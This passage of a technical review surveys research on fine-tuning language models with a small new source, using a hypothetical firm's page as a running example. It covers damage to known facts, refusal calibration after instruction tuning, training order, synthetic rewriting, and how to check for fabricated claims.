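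The researchers then made only some facts of one kind new. When the known examples of that kind stayed in the data, accuracy fell slowly until new facts made up the majority. When they removed those examples, accuracy fell sharply even with few new facts. The share of new facts within each kind therefore seems to matter more than the share in the whole dataset. But removing known examples also gives the model less practice at that kind of question. Training the model without any questions of that kind would show how much of the drop comes from the lost practice.

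The main result also held for real facts, where accuracy on the affected kind fell by 37% relative to the comparison model. In three other models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the relative falls were 50% to 81%. This is a problem for private sources, since all the Ostrey facts are new. Adding a few known facts late in training can help, as a later section explains.

### Attention to the name and the spread through wording

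Dang and colleagues also measured how much attention the model gave to the person's name as it began its answer. The larger the share of new facts, the less attention the name received. As in the experiment by Zucchet and colleagues, a model can infer only the form of the answer from the other words in a question, so if it relies on them, it will give plausible answers about the wrong person.

One experiment added a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values, to test whether the change in attention causes the errors. The penalty reduced the damage to known facts of the affected kind and to answers on the real-world questions. But on the real-world questions, attention to names fell even further than without the penalty. Lower attention to the name therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the penalty may have helped simply by limiting how much the model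 changed.

To see how errors spread between questions, the researchers then trained the model on new facts in one of 12 reasoning tasks, such as working out whether someone's birth year is odd, and tested it on variants of the same task about people it already knew. The drops below are relative to training on known facts.

| Test question, compared with the training question | Shared tokens | Fall in accuracy |
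|---|---|---|
| The same | 100% | 25.57% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.80% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.61% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.65% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.90% |

Wording mattered far more than meaning. Accuracy fell more on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether the birth year is even, than on elaborate paraphrases of the original question. The 5.90% drop isn't inevitable. In a separate run that also trained on known examples of the other reasoning tasks, accuracy on differently worded tasks about the same kind of fact didn't change on average.

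Shared wording alone can't be enough to cause the damage, because Kaplan and colleagues used the same question for identifiers and real places, and the identifiers did little harm. Their training data also included known places, which may have limited the damage. Most likely, similar names and similar wording both help errors spread. A model trained on "Who founded Ostrey Barometers?" would then be most at risk on questions about the founders of similarly named firms. This is only an inference, because no experiment here varied both factors together.

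### Whether the old facts are gone

When a model gets a known fact wrong after fine-tuning, training may have erased the fact, or the model may still hold it but fail to recall it. Gekhman and colleagues counted both cases together and left distinguishing them for later work.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, distinguished between losing information and no longer using it. They trained small models on sequences from an invented grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models quickly stopped producing sequences with the missing rules, but for orders of magnitude more training steps they could still interpret those rules when they appeared in a prompt. The researchers found a similar delay in a model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one. Neither experiment taught a model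 new facts, so they show only that a model can keep information it no longer uses in its answers.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) tests facts directly. In one setting, when a model was fine-tuned on new facts alone, its recall of old facts collapsed, recovered as training continued, and then declined more slowly. The training data didn't include the old facts, so the recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the collapse. The position of the new answers relative to the old ones determined whether recall recovered or declined steadily. This qualifies Kaplan and colleagues' finding that the answers matter little, at least outside their experiment with places and countries.

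For someone using the model, a fact it can't recall is effectively lost. But a single test during a temporary collapse in recall could overstate the lasting damage, so it helps to test held-out facts at several points in training.

### Three explanations

Researchers have suggested that learning new facts damages old ones because the model runs out of storage capacity, because it learns to guess, or because the new facts interfere with similar old ones.

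Lack of storage capacity is the least likely explanation when the new dataset is small. If each answer is one of about 200 countries, storing it takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, so a million answers take about 7.6 million bits. The model in this test had 1.5 billion parameters. A shortage of capacity should also damage old facts regardless of what the new places are called, yet learning about a million places named by identifiers did little harm.

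Interference fits the results on known facts best. It explains why name-like places do more damage than identifiers, and why the damage grows with the places' similarity to real cities. Kaplan and colleagues argue that these results also count against the guessing explanation, because the model had to learn answers it didn't know for both name-like places and identifiers.

That argument has a gap, because a model can easily recognise an identifier as unusual and so could learn to guess about identifiers without starting to guess about cities. More importantly, Kang and colleagues tested a version of the guessing explanation that is about unfamiliar questions. It doesn't predict that a model will start getting familiar questions wrong, and the model had reliably answered every question in Kaplan and colleagues' main test.

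Tests on known facts therefore can't show why the Ostrey model invents James Whitfield as manager of the Hull works. The model had never learned the manager's name, so fine-tuning had no old answer to damage. A model that invents a name would score the same on held-out known facts as one that declines to answer. Researchers studying invented answers need questions the model couldn't answer before fine-tuning.

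An experiment in *Stick to What You Know* comes closer to this. The researchers prepared three versions of an instruction dataset for Qwen 3 4B. Each version had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. Apart from some differences in length, the versions differed only in how many of the factual claims in the answers were known to the model. The researchers then asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people, many of them obscure.

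| Factual claims in training that the model knew | Refusals out of 500 | Supported claims in the other answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 214 | 51.8% |
| Half | 13 | 39.5% |
| None | 4 | 39.1% |

The number of refusals in training was the same each time, so it can't explain the difference. When every training answer used only known claims, the refusals marked the limit of what the model knew. Adding unknown claims to the answers made that limit less clear, and the model almost stopped refusing. Learning to guess would produce this pattern, but it isn't obvious that interference with old facts would.

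Nearly all the change came between the first two rows, so removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little. The share of supported claims is higher in the first row partly because that model refused to answer about many of the people it knew least about. It also made fewer supported claims in total, 2,679 compared with 4,268 for the model trained on half-known claims.

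## Whether instruction tuning reduces fabrication

Someone fine-tuning a model on the Ostrey page can often start from either the base model or the developer's instruction-tuned version. They may also have their own instruction data, which they can use before the page, after it or mixed in with it. Fine-tuning can quickly remove an instruction-tuned model's ability to say "I don't know", which is the ability that makes it look like the safer choice.

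Many studies of this question report only how many questions a model answers correctly. That measure rewards guessing, so a model that recalls more facts may also fabricate more than one that often declines to answer.

### Choosing the starting model

No published study seems to have fine-tuned matched base and instruction-tuned versions of a model on the same small source and counted the details each one invented. Studies of small sources usually start from only one of the two. Porwal and colleagues chose a chat model because they considered it more efficient with so few examples. Li and Liu also started from an instruction-tuned model, and their financial model still learned to invent amounts of money. Starting from an instruction-tuned model therefore doesn't prevent fabrication, but these studies can't show whether a base model would have fabricated more.

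The closest matched test is by Guerra, Paes and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering*. They trained LoRA adapters (the small added matrices) on about 17,000 Portuguese reports from oil drilling, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained one adapter directly on each instruction-tuned model. They trained another on the base version and then attached it to the instruction-tuned one:

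W′ = W_instruct + λ ΔW_base

Here ΔW_base is the change learned on the base model, and λ sets how strongly to apply it. The transferred adapter gave better answers at every checkpoint in both models. At full strength, the adapter trained directly on the instruction-tuned model did worse than no training. Guerra and colleagues suggest that predicting raw reports interferes with the model's ability to follow instructions. *IKnow* (2025) describes the same risk and notes that developers often don't publish the base model, which makes the transfer impossible.

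This experiment tested reading, since the relevant drilling records were in the prompt, so it doesn't measure fabrication from memory. BERTScore measures how similar an answer is to the reference in meaning, and Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure factual accuracy. An answer that dates the Hull works to 1952 instead of 1934 might lose very little of its score. At full strength, the transferred adapter mainly reduced precision, the extent to which the answer's content matches the reference, while recall stayed fairly stable. This may hint at fabrication, because invented additions would have this effect, but so would harmless padding.

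*Intern-S1* (2025), a report on a scientific model, also compares further pre-training from a base model with further pre-training from an instruction-tuned one. The results were similar in one comparison. In another, starting from the instruction-tuned model gave better results, probably because its earlier training had improved its coding. These tests measured general performance, so they don't show whether instruction tuning reduces fabrication either.

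### What instruction tuning can cost in recall

Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, found that base models can be better than instruction-tuned models at recalling facts from pre-training. The models answered 475 test questions from memory, without further fine-tuning. The questions covered six kinds of fact, including the area of a place and the city where a person died. Nearly 20% had no valid answer, such as the city where a living person died, and an empty answer to those earned full marks.

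The base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.684 out of 1 and the instruction-tuned version scored 0.568, but Khalil and Mourad tested them differently. The base model completed unfinished statements, such as "The total area of Vygozero is", after seeing several finished ones. The instruction-tuned model answered through its chat interface, and its answers were checked by a different procedure. Khalil and Mourad therefore also tested four pairs of models with the same completion system. In a separate check on 100 questions about area, they sampled 8 to 12 answers per question and recorded how often at least one was right.

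| Model | Score lost with the instruction-tuned weights | Right area in at least one sample, base | Right area in at least one sample, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.085 | 95% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.085 | 84% | 47% |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.016 | 90% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.000 | 82% | 77% |

How much knowledge a model loses therefore depends on how the developer tuned it. Khalil and Mourad say the tuned Gemma 3 27B forgot facts, but a dozen samples can't distinguish a forgotten answer from one that has only become rare. These models are also larger than most that a small team would fine-tune. The result matters most for held-out known facts, because an instruction-tuned model may already recall fewer of them before it sees the Ostrey page. Kaplan and colleagues' model also lost a little of this knowledge when trained on ordinary instruction data, as the previous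 section described.

The base model could leave questions unanswered without being trained to refuse. Its example prompts included some answers of "none", and the system gave a city of death only if at least 40% of 128 samples agreed on it. The system also checked separately whether the person was still alive. The final system returned nothing for 89% of the questions without a valid answer, and 72% of its empty answers were right. A base model can therefore decline reliably enough to be useful, although this method requires many more samples per question.

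### Where readiness to decline comes from

The label "instruction-tuned" says little about how readily a model declines. *Stick to What You Know* tested three published versions of OLMo 3 7B, each from a later stage of training, by asking for biographies of 500 people:

| Latest stage of training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning on example answers | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% |
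| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% |

After instruction tuning on example answers, the model had almost no tendency to refuse. Its tendency to refuse came mostly from the later preference training. The preference-trained versions also made slightly more supported claims in total, so the extra refusals didn't reduce the useful information they gave overall. Someone choosing a starting model should therefore check whether it has had preference training, or test it on unanswerable questions.

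Fine-tuning can undo much of this. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HotpotQA, a public set of factual questions. Afterwards the model was much less likely to admit ignorance. (Their "base LLM" is this instruction-tuned model before fine-tuning, so the study doesn't compare it with a true base model.)

The researchers argue that the fine-tuned model still had internal information about which questions it couldn't answer, but its responses no longer reflected this. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a question is answerable. The probes separated the two kinds of question well, even when trained on the original model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned one. When the researchers trained the fine-tuned model further on examples that included "I don't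 know" answers, much of its earlier behaviour returned after only 60 weight updates.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning left a useful signal intact, but the title overstates it. The unanswerable questions in this experiment came from FalseQA, where each question rests on a false premise. A probe might detect that the premise is odd without detecting whether the model has stored a particular fact. "Who managed the Hull works?" is an ordinary question, so a model that never learned Tobias Renn's name may give no comparable signal. The quick recovery is also hard to interpret without a control, because a base model might learn to refuse just as fast. The 60 updates would then show only that refusal is easy to teach.

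### Restoring a fifth of the weights

Shi and colleagues' repair method, Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration, returns selected neurons to their values before fine-tuning. It estimates a neuron's importance to a task from the average squared gradient of the loss, which measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in that neuron's weights. Each neuron's priority for restoration is

r = s_honesty × log(s_honesty / s_task)

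where s_honesty is its importance for declining properly and s_task its importance for the new task. A neuron with s_honesty = 4 and s_task = 1 has a priority of 5.5, while one that matters equally to both has a priority of zero.

The method takes the top half of the neurons in each layer and restores them in the 40% of layers where fine-tuning changed them most, relative to their original size. This restores 20% of the parameters. The restored neurons no longer fit well with the rest of the network, so a final adjustment brings their layers' outputs on the honesty examples closer to the original ones. The repair took about four minutes and used 256 examples, half for honesty and half for the task.

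The table shows results averaged over five sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are correct. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. MedMCQA is a set of medical exam questions.

| Fine-tuned on | Repaired? | F1 | Refusal gap | Accuracy on the new task |
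|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No | 52.0% | 31.1 pp | 30.7% |
| HotpotQA | Yes | 72.8% | 42.6 pp | 30.3% |
| MedMCQA | No | 57.2% | 34.6 pp | 10.3% |
| MedMCQA | Yes | 73.0% | 46.2 pp | 10.3% |

The F1 scores overstate the repair. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses every question gets an F1 of 67%. Another method in the study, which mixed refusal examples into fine-tuning on HotpotQA, produced a model that refused nearly everything but still scored about 67% on three of the tests, with a refusal gap of only 1 to 7 points.

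The refusal gap is a more informative measure, and it improved on four of the five tests. On FalseQA, however, repairing the model trained on HotpotQA narrowed the gap from 23.3 to 17.6 points, even though F1 rose from 56.5% to 68.3%. The repaired model refused more often on FalseQA but was worse at choosing which questions to refuse. Shi and colleagues report recovering 33.25% of the lost honesty overall, but their main table omits the model's scores before fine-tuning, so readers can't tell from it how much of the original behaviour is still missing.

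None of these tests checks details from a newly learned source. A repaired Ostrey model might decline questions about a Leeds works that never existed and still invent the manager of the Hull works. Restoring a fifth of the weights might also erase some of the Ostrey facts. The unchanged task accuracy is only weak evidence that these facts would survive, because HotpotQA and medical questions draw heavily on knowledge the model may already have had.

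### Questions before documents

Developers usually train a model on new documents first and on questions afterwards. Jiang, Sun and colleagues found that reversing this order improves recall in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024). They reasoned that a model should learn how people ask for facts before it stores them from dense text.

They trained Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about films from 2023 and tested it on questions about 256 of them, the test articles. The training questions concerned the other 1,720 articles, so the model never trained on the test questions. The 7B model's exact-match scores were:

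| Order of training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No training | 9.5% |
| Test articles only | 27.6% |
| All articles, then questions about the other articles | 30.3% |
| Articles and questions mixed together | 39.4% |
| The other articles and their questions together, then test articles | 45.4% |
| Questions, then the same questions with their articles, then test articles | 48.1% |

In the standard order, the model could predict the test articles almost perfectly but answered fewer than a third of the questions. Mixing the test articles into the question stage to keep the model from forgetting them made no difference (30.2%), so forgetting was not the main problem. Order mattered even within the combined stage. The model scored 38.2% when each question appeared three times in a row before its article, and 27.2% when the article came first.

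"Instruction-tuned" in the title means trained on short factual questions paired with articles, which can mislead someone choosing a model today. The comparison didn't include Meta's chat version of Llama 2, and an ordinary assistant model may not have the same advantage. Training the 7B model on questions alone before the test articles raised its score by just one point over training on the test articles only.

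A company with only one page of its own could still use public documents and questions for the first stage of training. When that stage covered subjects other than film, the model scored 36.9%, compared with 23.6% when training followed the standard order.

A later experiment supports mixing the two formats. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, trained three models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 10,000 invented people and on questions about half of them. They then tested the models on questions about the other half. Models trained on a mix of biographies and questions throughout scored more than 38 points higher than models trained on the biographies first, although both kinds of model had stored the biographies.

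The models differed in how they retrieved the facts. After mixed training, a statement and a question about the same fact usually produced similar internal vectors. For one attribute, 76% of the pairs in the Llama model passed the threshold that separated successful from failed recall, compared with 20% when biographies came first. Zhang and colleagues didn't test training on questions first, so we can't tell from their result whether that order works better than mixing in newer models.

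These studies measure recall but not refusals. Jiang and colleagues trained only on questions with answers, so their models probably answered nearly everything. If so, a rise from 30.3% to 48.1% correct means wrong answers fell from about 70% to 52% of questions, though exact match counts some acceptable paraphrases as wrong. Better recall would then leave fewer gaps for the model to fill with invented details, but it wouldn't teach the model to decline a question the source can't answer.

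### Keeping instruction data within what the model knows

As the previous section described, a Qwen model almost stopped refusing when half the factual claims in its instruction data were unknown to it. *Stick to What You Know* introduces Recall Rewrite, a data preparation method based on that finding. Another model splits each training answer into claims and writes five questions about each one. The base model answers every question twice, from memory. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The other model then removes the unknown claims, or replaces the whole answer with a refusal if too little is left.

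The researchers applied this to 3,468 general instruction examples and trained the base version of Qwen 3 4B on the result. The comparison model trained on the original answers. Both then wrote biographies of the same 500 people:

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims (approximate) | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% |

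Based on the other figures, total unsupported claims fell by almost 80%, but total supported claims also fell by half. Among the biographies the models wrote, the average number of supported claims stayed at about 10, while unsupported claims dropped from 18 to 8. Refusals again explain part of that drop. According to the paper, almost all refusals were for people or things about which the original model had fabricated facts, although the rewritten version also refused to write about some well-known people or things.

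OLMo 3 7B improved less, from 37.3% of claims supported to 47.3%, with 120 refusals. The official Qwen 3 instruction-tuned model, which has had much more training, refused about as often as the Recall Rewrite model but made more supported claims (6,100) and had a higher percentage supported (60.5%). Careful data preparation therefore doesn't provide everything that a developer's full training does.

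The drawback is clearer on a test that makes questions unanswerable by replacing nouns in ordinary questions with invented terms. The Qwen model with Recall Rewrite refused 79% of the unanswerable questions, up from 51%, but it also refused about 47% of the answerable ones, up from 24%. A company might accept those extra refusals for questions about medical dosages, but probably not for questions about a product manual.

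*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) separates these effects better, because it reports accuracy, length and refusals for every model. It started from three instruction-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters and trained them to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. The training text came either from Wikipedia or from the model itself. The researchers then filtered the claims, using either Wikipedia or a probe that predicted from the model's activations whether a claim was true. They matched the number of claims across these datasets so that a shorter training text couldn't explain the differences. These are the results for Mistral 7B on biographies of people outside the training data:

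| Training text | Claims supported | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, claims chosen by the probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| The model's own, claims chosen at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| The model's own, claims Wikipedia supports | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| The model's own, claims chosen by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

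The random selection accounts for about half of the gain, so much of the improvement came from teaching the model to write less and refuse more. The model trained on its own probe-selected claims was 22 points more accurate than the one trained on Wikipedia, though its responses were similar in length and it refused only slightly more often. The probe's selection contained more false claims than the selection checked against Wikipedia, yet it produced the more accurate model. Training on true but unfamiliar text can even make a model less accurate. The supported share of Llama 2's plot summaries fell from 47.4% to 25.8% after training on Wikipedia summaries.

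Part of the probe's advantage has a simpler explanation. The claims that only the probe accepted were usually shorter and less detailed than those that only the Wikipedia check accepted. A model trained on "Marrack was a businesswoman" may learn to make vague statements that are easier to support than "Marrack founded the firm in 1911", and counting claims doesn't correct for this.

Training a model on its own writing doesn't reliably reduce fabrication without a filter. In *Stick to What You Know*, replacing the training answers with the base model's own unfiltered answers brought no improvement, and only 34.0% of the claims in the biographies were supported. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, training on randomly chosen claims from a model's own writing worked better than training on Wikipedia text for plot summaries, but worse for medical terms in two of the three models.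 Filtering out unfamiliar claims helped much more consistently.

Both approaches are relevant to the general instruction data that someone might use alongside the Ostrey page, but neither can be applied directly to the page. All of the page's facts are new to the model, so Recall Rewrite would remove the founder, the fire and the sale, and leave little except refusals. Keeping unfamiliar facts out of the instruction data might help the model continue to decline to answer when it should, but neither study tested this while also training the model on a new source.

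## Choosing and wording the training data

Someone with the Ostrey page can train a model on it as it stands, on many model-written versions of it, or on questions made from it, and can mix in other material. These choices affect how many facts the model learns, and so how many gaps it can fill with invented facts. Most experiments on these choices, like the studies of instruction tuning, count only correct answers.

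### How many facts, and of what kind

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) provide the broadest comparison of training data for small sources in *From Style to Facts*. They trained almost 700 LoRA versions of two commercial Google models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, and gave each version six kinds of test. Both models are probably larger than anything a small team would train, but the main patterns were the same in each.

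Each version was trained on 20, 200 or 4,000 facts, with 20 facts per subject. The subjects were real or invented people, companies and species, or a character for the model to play. Some facts were numerical, such as how many yellow cards a referee had issued. Others were categorical, such as which fossils occur together, or emotional, such as how a baker feels when dough rises. Each fact had about 10,000 characters of training text. The researchers kept a test question only if the model answered it correctly five times out of five with the information in its prompt, so later wrong answers meant that the model had failed to learn the fact.

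Accuracy fell roughly as a power law as the number of facts grew, even though the amount of training text and the number of epochs grew too. Lack of storage is again an unlikely reason. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates from controlled experiments that models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, so 4,000 facts would use very little of the capacity of a model with a billion parameters. Whatever the cause, it makes sense to leave out facts that nobody will ask about.

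Numbers were harder to learn than categorical facts, especially from articles. Wrong numbers nearly always had the right order of magnitude but were rarely close. One model gave 912 as the number of donors to a legal campaign, when the answer was 578. A model therefore probably needs more training on the dates and the £240,000 from the Ostrey page than on the names.

Whether the subject was real or invented made little difference to how easily models learned the facts. This partly answers Gekhman and colleagues' concern that models may handle made-up facts differently.

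### Why one wording isn't enough

A model can recite a text but be unable to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed why in an earlier part of the *Physics of Language Models* series. They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences in a fixed order, from birth date to place of work. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about half the people and tested it on the other half.

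The model predicted the start of each fact in the biographies with over 99% accuracy but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. A model with 682 million parameters, trained for 1,350 passes over the biographies, also failed.

The reason is that a language model predicts each word from the text before it. In these biographies, the employer comes after the person's name, birth date, birthplace, university and major. The model can therefore use the details after the name to predict the employer, without linking the employer to the name. Those details are missing when a question supplies only the name. To test this explanation, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict the employer from the model's internal activations. Accuracy was about 2% for activations taken just after the name and nearly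 100% for those taken just before the employer.

Varying the biographies forced the model to make the direct link:

| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five copies in different orders, same wording | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
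| Five wordings in different orders | 96.6% |

Replacing "he" or "she" with the full name helped too. The Ostrey page uses "it" for the firm that opened a second works in 1934, so a rewritten version should name the firm in every sentence.

A pre-trained model probably needs less variety than this, because it has already learned to link many facts to names. Allen-Zhu and Li found that training a model on varied biographies of some people improved its recall of facts about people who had only one. Even so, Jiang and colleagues' pre-trained Llama 2 model memorised articles that it often couldn't answer questions about.

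### Documents or questions

Zhao and colleagues compared five training formats: question-answer pairs, the same pairs inside longer conversations, questions answered in character, Wikipedia-style articles, and reasoning problems that use a fact in an intermediate step. The tests included direct questions, articles with gaps to fill, and reasoning problems.

Training on question-answer pairs gave the best or nearly the best results on everything except reasoning. It worked better than training on articles even when the test was to fill gaps in articles. Training on articles worked poorly on every test, especially on direct questions. Training on reasoning problems worked best on reasoning tests but worse on direct questions, and reasoning scores stayed fairly low with every kind of training data. A model may therefore give both dates correctly and still fail to work out how many years after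 its founding Ostrey opened the Hull works.

In an experiment closer to ordinary practice, Zhao and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Pro for 40 epochs on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024. The model then answered only 11% of questions about the articles correctly. The same model learned to write in ten different tones well enough that a grader matched 96.3% of its responses to the right tone.

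They have no firm explanation for why articles do so badly. The amount of text per fact was the same in every format, but an article packs many facts together. One sample article about a shrub has more than a dozen figures in two paragraphs. A question puts the subject's name close to the answer, and Allen-Zhu and Li's model failed to link the two.

Documents are still useful alongside questions. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model from the start on both the biographies of everyone and questions about half the people. The model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even when each person had only one biography.

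### Turning a small source into a large one

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, started with 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. They had GPT-4 Turbo list the people, places and ideas in each text, then describe how pairs and groups of three were related. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times the original amount.

Training on the descriptions of relations for two epochs, with some general web text, raised Llama 3 8B's score on multiple-choice questions from 39.5% to 56.2%. Letting the model look up passages without this training raised its score to 60.4%, so training achieved 80% of the gain from lookup. Training on the original books made the model worse. Simple paraphrases helped less than the descriptions of relations, and the gains from them soon slowed.

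This study also counted false claims by having the models summarise the books from memory and GPT-4 check each claim. When asked for more detail, the model trained on the original books added false claims but few important true ones. The model trained on the expanded text added many more important claims, with only a small rise in false ones.

Yang and colleagues explain the gains with a simplified model in which the source is a network of stated relations. After t rewriting steps, the share of all possible relations that the trained model knows is roughly

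Acc(t) = p + C × (1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of relations stated in the source, and C is the further share that can be worked out from it. Some relations are easier to bring out by rewriting than others, so a fraction μ(k) of them has a chance aₖ of appearing at each step. Gains are quick at first, then slow, and stop at p + C. Rewriting can bring out that Tobias Renn worked for a firm founded by Edith Marrack, but it can't add the firm's headcount, because that can't be worked out from the source.

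Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, left the choice of rewriting method to the model. For each document, it proposed study strategies, such as placing events on a timeline, and then applied them one at a time. They used the Wikipedia articles behind 3,449 difficult trivia questions, and a set of company filings. Each rewriting method produced 3.5 to 4 billion words. The scores are for Llama 3.1 8B:

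| Training text | Trivia questions correct | Questions about stated financial facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Question-answer pairs | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading, general strategies | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Active Reading, strategies aimed at the test | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| None, but with the documents in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% |

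The model learned more from Active Reading than from the generated question-answer pairs, even though the pairs contained the most answers in a check of 100 trivia questions, so missing facts don't explain the differences. Active Reading produced the most varied text, which fits the biography experiment.

Four billion words is over a million per trivia question, far more than a company would generate from a short manual. Question-answer pairs did well with less text, and their gains levelled off as the amount grew, so they're a sensible first choice on a small budget.

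### When the rewriting model invents

A model that rewrites the source documents can make up facts, and a model trained on its output will learn them as readily as the real ones. Yang and colleagues read a few of the books, checked some of the generated text against them and found no errors. They attribute this to the strength of GPT-4 Turbo and warn that harder material, such as a research paper, might lead to more errors. Lin and colleagues measured how varied the generated text was and how many answers it contained, but those measures don't show how much of it was false. Their paraphrasing prompt included an instruction not to add material, but their Active Reading prompt did not.

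Asking how things in a short source are related can lead the rewriting model to invent connections. The Ostrey page mentions about eight people, places and events, which make 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, and many of these have no stated connection. If a prompt asks how Tobias Renn is related to the fire of 1952, the model may make up a claim that Renn took over the Whitby orders afterwards. The prompt should let the model answer that the page doesn't connect them, and a program can then discard those answers.

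The most important check is to compare the list of facts with the page by hand before any rewriting, because an error in the list will appear in every version. A program can then flag names and numbers that aren't on the page. It will also flag correct calculations, such as the 23 years between 1911 and 1934. It will miss the invented sentence about Renn and the fire, which uses only names from the page. Catching that sentence requires checking each claim against the page, with a judge model and some reading by hand.

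A training set can still contain fabricated claims even if a random sample of 100 claims has none. The 95% Wilson interval for the fabrication rate would extend to 3.7%, or as many as 74 claims in a training set of 2,000.

### Text written by a larger model

Wee and Baghdadi found that a 7B model gave an average of 125% more wrong answers when trained on a 13B model's answers instead of its own. The increase ranged from 44% after two epochs to 234% after four, with no steady trend, so the average is a poor guide to any single run.

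Later results from Lin and colleagues separate the effect of wording from the effect of knowledge, because both models wrote their text from the same documents. Llama 8B scored 66.3% after training on its own text and 62.3% after training on text from the 70B model. The 70B model also did better on its own text, scoring 77.1% compared with 71.5% on the 8B model's text. They suggest that a model may learn best from text close to its knowledge and abilities. But a small model may also invent more facts while rewriting, and a four-point gain wouldn't justify that.

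*Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (2024) instead teaches a model the unfamiliar facts in its training answers before it learns the task. One LoRA adapter learns the facts. A second then learns the task, such as writing a biography, while the first supplies the facts. This way, the second adapter isn't trained to give answers without the necessary knowledge, and the user keeps only that adapter. Trained entirely on invented facts, the method beat every comparison method trained on real data at long-form writing. Training on the same invented facts without the first stage gave the worst results. GPT-4 wrote the data, which may account for some of the advantage, although the researchers also tested data written by Llama.

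The method is better suited to general instruction data. It wouldn't work unmodified for the Ostrey page, because discarding the first adapter would discard the page's facts. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* and *Stick to What You Know* later filtered out claims the model hadn't already learned, for the same purpose.

### What to mix in

A small source may not contain enough questions to teach a base model how to answer them. In *60 Data Points are Sufficient to Fine-Tune LLMs for Question-Answering*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that 60 examples were enough for four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Larger sets helped little and sometimes made the models worse.

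The choice of those 60 made a large difference. Qwen-2-7B correctly answered 72.7% of questions about its best-known facts after training on facts it had never completed correctly in 210 attempts, compared with 96.0% after training on well-known facts. The 72.7% figure varied between random training sets, with a standard deviation of about 8 points, but the other three models showed the same pattern.

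This damage came surprisingly early, after only four weight updates (60 examples in batches of 16). Gekhman and colleagues, by contrast, saw most of the damage after the model had memorised the new facts. Perhaps a base model learns the task itself less well from answers it can't connect to the questions. Whatever the cause, the training data should include questions about known facts. These should cover the same kinds of fact as the source, since a kind does the most harm when every training example of it is new to the model.

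The evidence on adding general web text is less clear. Lin and colleagues made it 10% of their main training mix, but found that leaving it out improved the trivia score by a couple of points. It seemed to matter more in larger runs that added other Wikipedia articles. In some of these runs, models misplaced details. For example, when asked who won a certain award in 2010, one model named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in a different year according to the same document. Recall recovered when general text made up almost half of the mix. But the other articles and the total amount of training had also increased, so general text may not fully explain the recovery.

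### Whether text from the right field helps

In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on plenty of reliable text from the same field makes a model more accurate. They used SciFactCheck, a benchmark of 2,500 prompts about concepts from five fields. Each of 18 models wrote a paragraph from memory and then listed references. A program checked the claims against a survey or encyclopedia article on the concept and looked up the references in a publication database.

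Seven of the models were science-tuned versions of general ones. In both scores, 1 is the best possible:

| General model and its science-tuned version | Support for claims, before and after | Valid references, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B, SciTulu | 0.627, 0.632 | 0.059, 0.013 |
| Tulu 2 70B, SciTulu | 0.656, 0.655 | 0.300, 0.177 |
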